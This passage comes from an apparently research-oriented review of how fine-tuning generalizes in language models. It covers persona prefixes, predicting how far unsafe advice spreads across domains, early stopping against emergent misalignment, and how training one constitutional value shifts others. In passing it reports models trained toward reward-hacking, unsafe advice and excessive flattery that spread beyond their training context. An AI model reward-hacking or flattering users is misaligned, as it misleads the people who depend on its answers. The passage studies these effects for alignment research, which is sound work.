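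The persona and similarity accounts can both be true. A model might treat insecure code and harmful advice as similar because the same malicious persona could write both. This would explain why the same insecure code had no such effect when the user had asked for it, since it no longer suggested a malicious author. Distance between prompts doesn't capture this kind of similarity because it leaves out the answers.

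### Changing the similarity on purpose

The studies of distance report correlations, which could arise because some other property of the prompts affects both distance and harm. An experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) changed the similarity directly. The researchers trained a model under a prefix, an opening text that gave it a character such as "Playful Mentor" or "Competitor". Behaviour learned under a prefix tends to appear more often under that prefix than under the model's default prefix.

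The researchers first trained the model to respond to 8,000 ordinary web texts under the new prefix as it would under the default one, which brought the new character closer to the default. They then taught the model a behaviour under the new prefix and measured the behaviour's *narrowness*, or how far it stayed confined to its training context. Narrowness was lower in all nine conditions than with training that skipped the first step. For reward-hacking, it fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 for the Playful Mentor and from 34.6 to 2.0 for the Competitor.

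This is better evidence than a correlation that similarity causes generalization. However, the first step may have changed more than the similarity, because it trained the model to ignore the prefix. When the researchers made the Playful Mentor more similar to other characters, the effects varied by behaviour.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, took another approach to prediction. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one domain and compared the rates of unsafe answers inside and outside it. Across models and training settings, the two rates followed roughly one line for each pair of domains:

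Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how quickly behaviour outside the domain changes with behaviour inside it. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the lines to all but one model and used them to predict the remaining one. The lines typically explained about 67% of the variation in unsafe answers outside the domain.

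Ordinary settings such as the learning rate mostly moved models along the line, but restricting training to certain layers could change its slope. For models trained on medical advice and tested on questions about home repairs and other do-it-yourself tasks, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If a rate of 50% inside the domain corresponds to 30% outside in both cases, a rate of 84% inside corresponds to about 54% outside with the steeper slope and 44% with the shallower one.

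This result is a problem for any prediction that uses only the original model's activations. Those activations, and therefore the distances between prompts, are the same whichever layers someone later trains, yet the behaviour spreads by different amounts. The gradient products from the earlier account of neural networks don't have this limitation, because they include only the parameters that training can change. Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure the similarity of their domains, so their results can't show whether either kind of similarity predicts the slopes. Restricting the layers made little difference for excessive flattery, which spread to other domains almost completely.

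Similarity may also affect how early in training a behaviour changes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping early could prevent emergent misalignment after training on code, but not after training on reckless medical advice, where the misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. One suggested explanation is that behaviours close to the training task in the model's representations degrade first. This fits the order in which misalignment appeared, since advice to patients is closer to general questions about values than code is, but two datasets are too few to establish a trend. Betley and colleagues were less hopeful about early stopping, even for code.

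### Training one value and measuring others

Good behaviour, which developers usually want to teach, can also spread in unexpected ways. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured the effects on many others. They started with 211 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and kept 66, removing those that were too vague, too specific to Claude, hard to test in one conversation or close to duplicates. The 66 include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and being considerate towards third parties.

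They used four pretrained models from the Olmo and Qwen families, two with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two with 30 to 32 billion. They trained each model in two ways:

- In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learned from 5,000 synthetic answers that followed the value.
- In *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, a model learned from 4,000 pairs of answers to favour the one that followed the value better. Existing datasets had enough suitable pairs for only 49 of the values.

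To measure the effects, the researchers generated 11,188 situations in which two of the 66 values recommended different actions. For example, honesty might conflict with sparing someone's feelings. Another model scored how well each response followed each value. If *a* is a model's average score for value *v*₂ before training on *v*₁, and *a′* is the score afterwards, the effect of *v*₁ on *v*₂ is

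G(*v*₁, *v*₂) = (*a′* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) if the score rises, and (*a′* − *a*)/*a* if it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 gives an effect of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because training closed a quarter of the gap to 1. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5, because training removed half of the initial 0.6. With 49 trained values and 66 tested ones, each combination of model and training method produces a table of 49 × 66 effects.

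Training on one value had large side effects on others. For the smaller Qwen model trained with DPO, the average effect on the trained value was 0.33, and the average absolute effect on other values was 0.18.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the tables from the similarity between values. They compared five ways to represent a value as a list of numbers. All except the first used a set of questions with *supporting* answers, which follow the value, and *opposing* answers, which go against it.

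| Predictor | How it represents a value |
|---|---|
| Description embedding | A text-embedding model encodes the value's written definition |
| Behaviour embedding | The same text-embedding model encodes supporting and opposing answers, and the researchers take the average difference |
| Persona vector | The language model's average activations for supporting answers, minus those for opposing answers |
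| Gradient direction | The average direction in which DPO on these answers would push the model's activations |
| Weight difference | The model's parameters after brief training on supporting answers, minus its parameters after training on opposing ones |

For each predictor, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of values and correlated it with the effects in the tables, leaving out the effects of training a value on that value itself. Description embeddings had a rank correlation of only 0.05, so values with similar definitions were hardly more likely to affect each other. The best activation-based similarity reached 0.45. Behaviour embeddings did much better than description embeddings, although the same text model produced both, so much of the improvement came from looking at what a value leads a model to do.

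None of these scores could have predicted the tables perfectly, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions. Training on honesty might affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty, an asymmetry like the one Tversky found in people's judgments. To estimate how much this matters, Liu and colleagues averaged the two directions and correlated the result with the original tables. The correlation was 0.89, which is the highest a symmetric score could achieve, and the best predictor reached about half of that.

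The correlation of 0.45 may be a stronger result than Li and colleagues' −0.73, despite its smaller size, because it covers more than 3,000 individual pairs of values with no averaging over groups. By the earlier formula, averaging over groups of 20 would raise a correlation of 0.45 to about 0.91. The researchers also chose the layer for the persona vectors by how well the vectors steered the model, without using the effects they wanted to predict. Other layers gave much the same similarities.

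The training method affected the tables more than the model did. The correlations Liu and colleagues report between pairs of tables average about 0.91 when the models differ but the method is the same, and 0.65 when the methods differ. The two methods also used different training data, which could explain the difference. Either way, a similarity score that ignores how developers will train the model leaves out an important factor.

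The researchers also trained the smaller Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values, and tested whether each resulting model kept following its values when the conversation already contained a reply that violated them. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors held to their values more reliably, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written definitions did not significantly predict this.

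No person judged how similar the values were, so the contrast between 0.05 and 0.45 doesn't show that models relate values differently from people. A text-embedding model compares wording and topic, and all the definitions follow the same template. It could place "substantive medical guidance" near "substantive legal help" because both definitions mention substantive, actionable answers and disclaimers. A person asked which values an assistant would probably combine might instead connect a willingness to explore dark themes in fiction with avoiding a preachy tone.

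Human judgments could therefore predict the effects much better than 0.05, or no better. To find out, researchers could ask people to rate how similar the 66 values are and correlate the ratings with the existing tables. They could also ask people to predict which other values would change after training on one of them. If people's ratings or predictions matched the tables less well than the model's activations did, that would be direct evidence that people and models relate values differently in ways that affect training.
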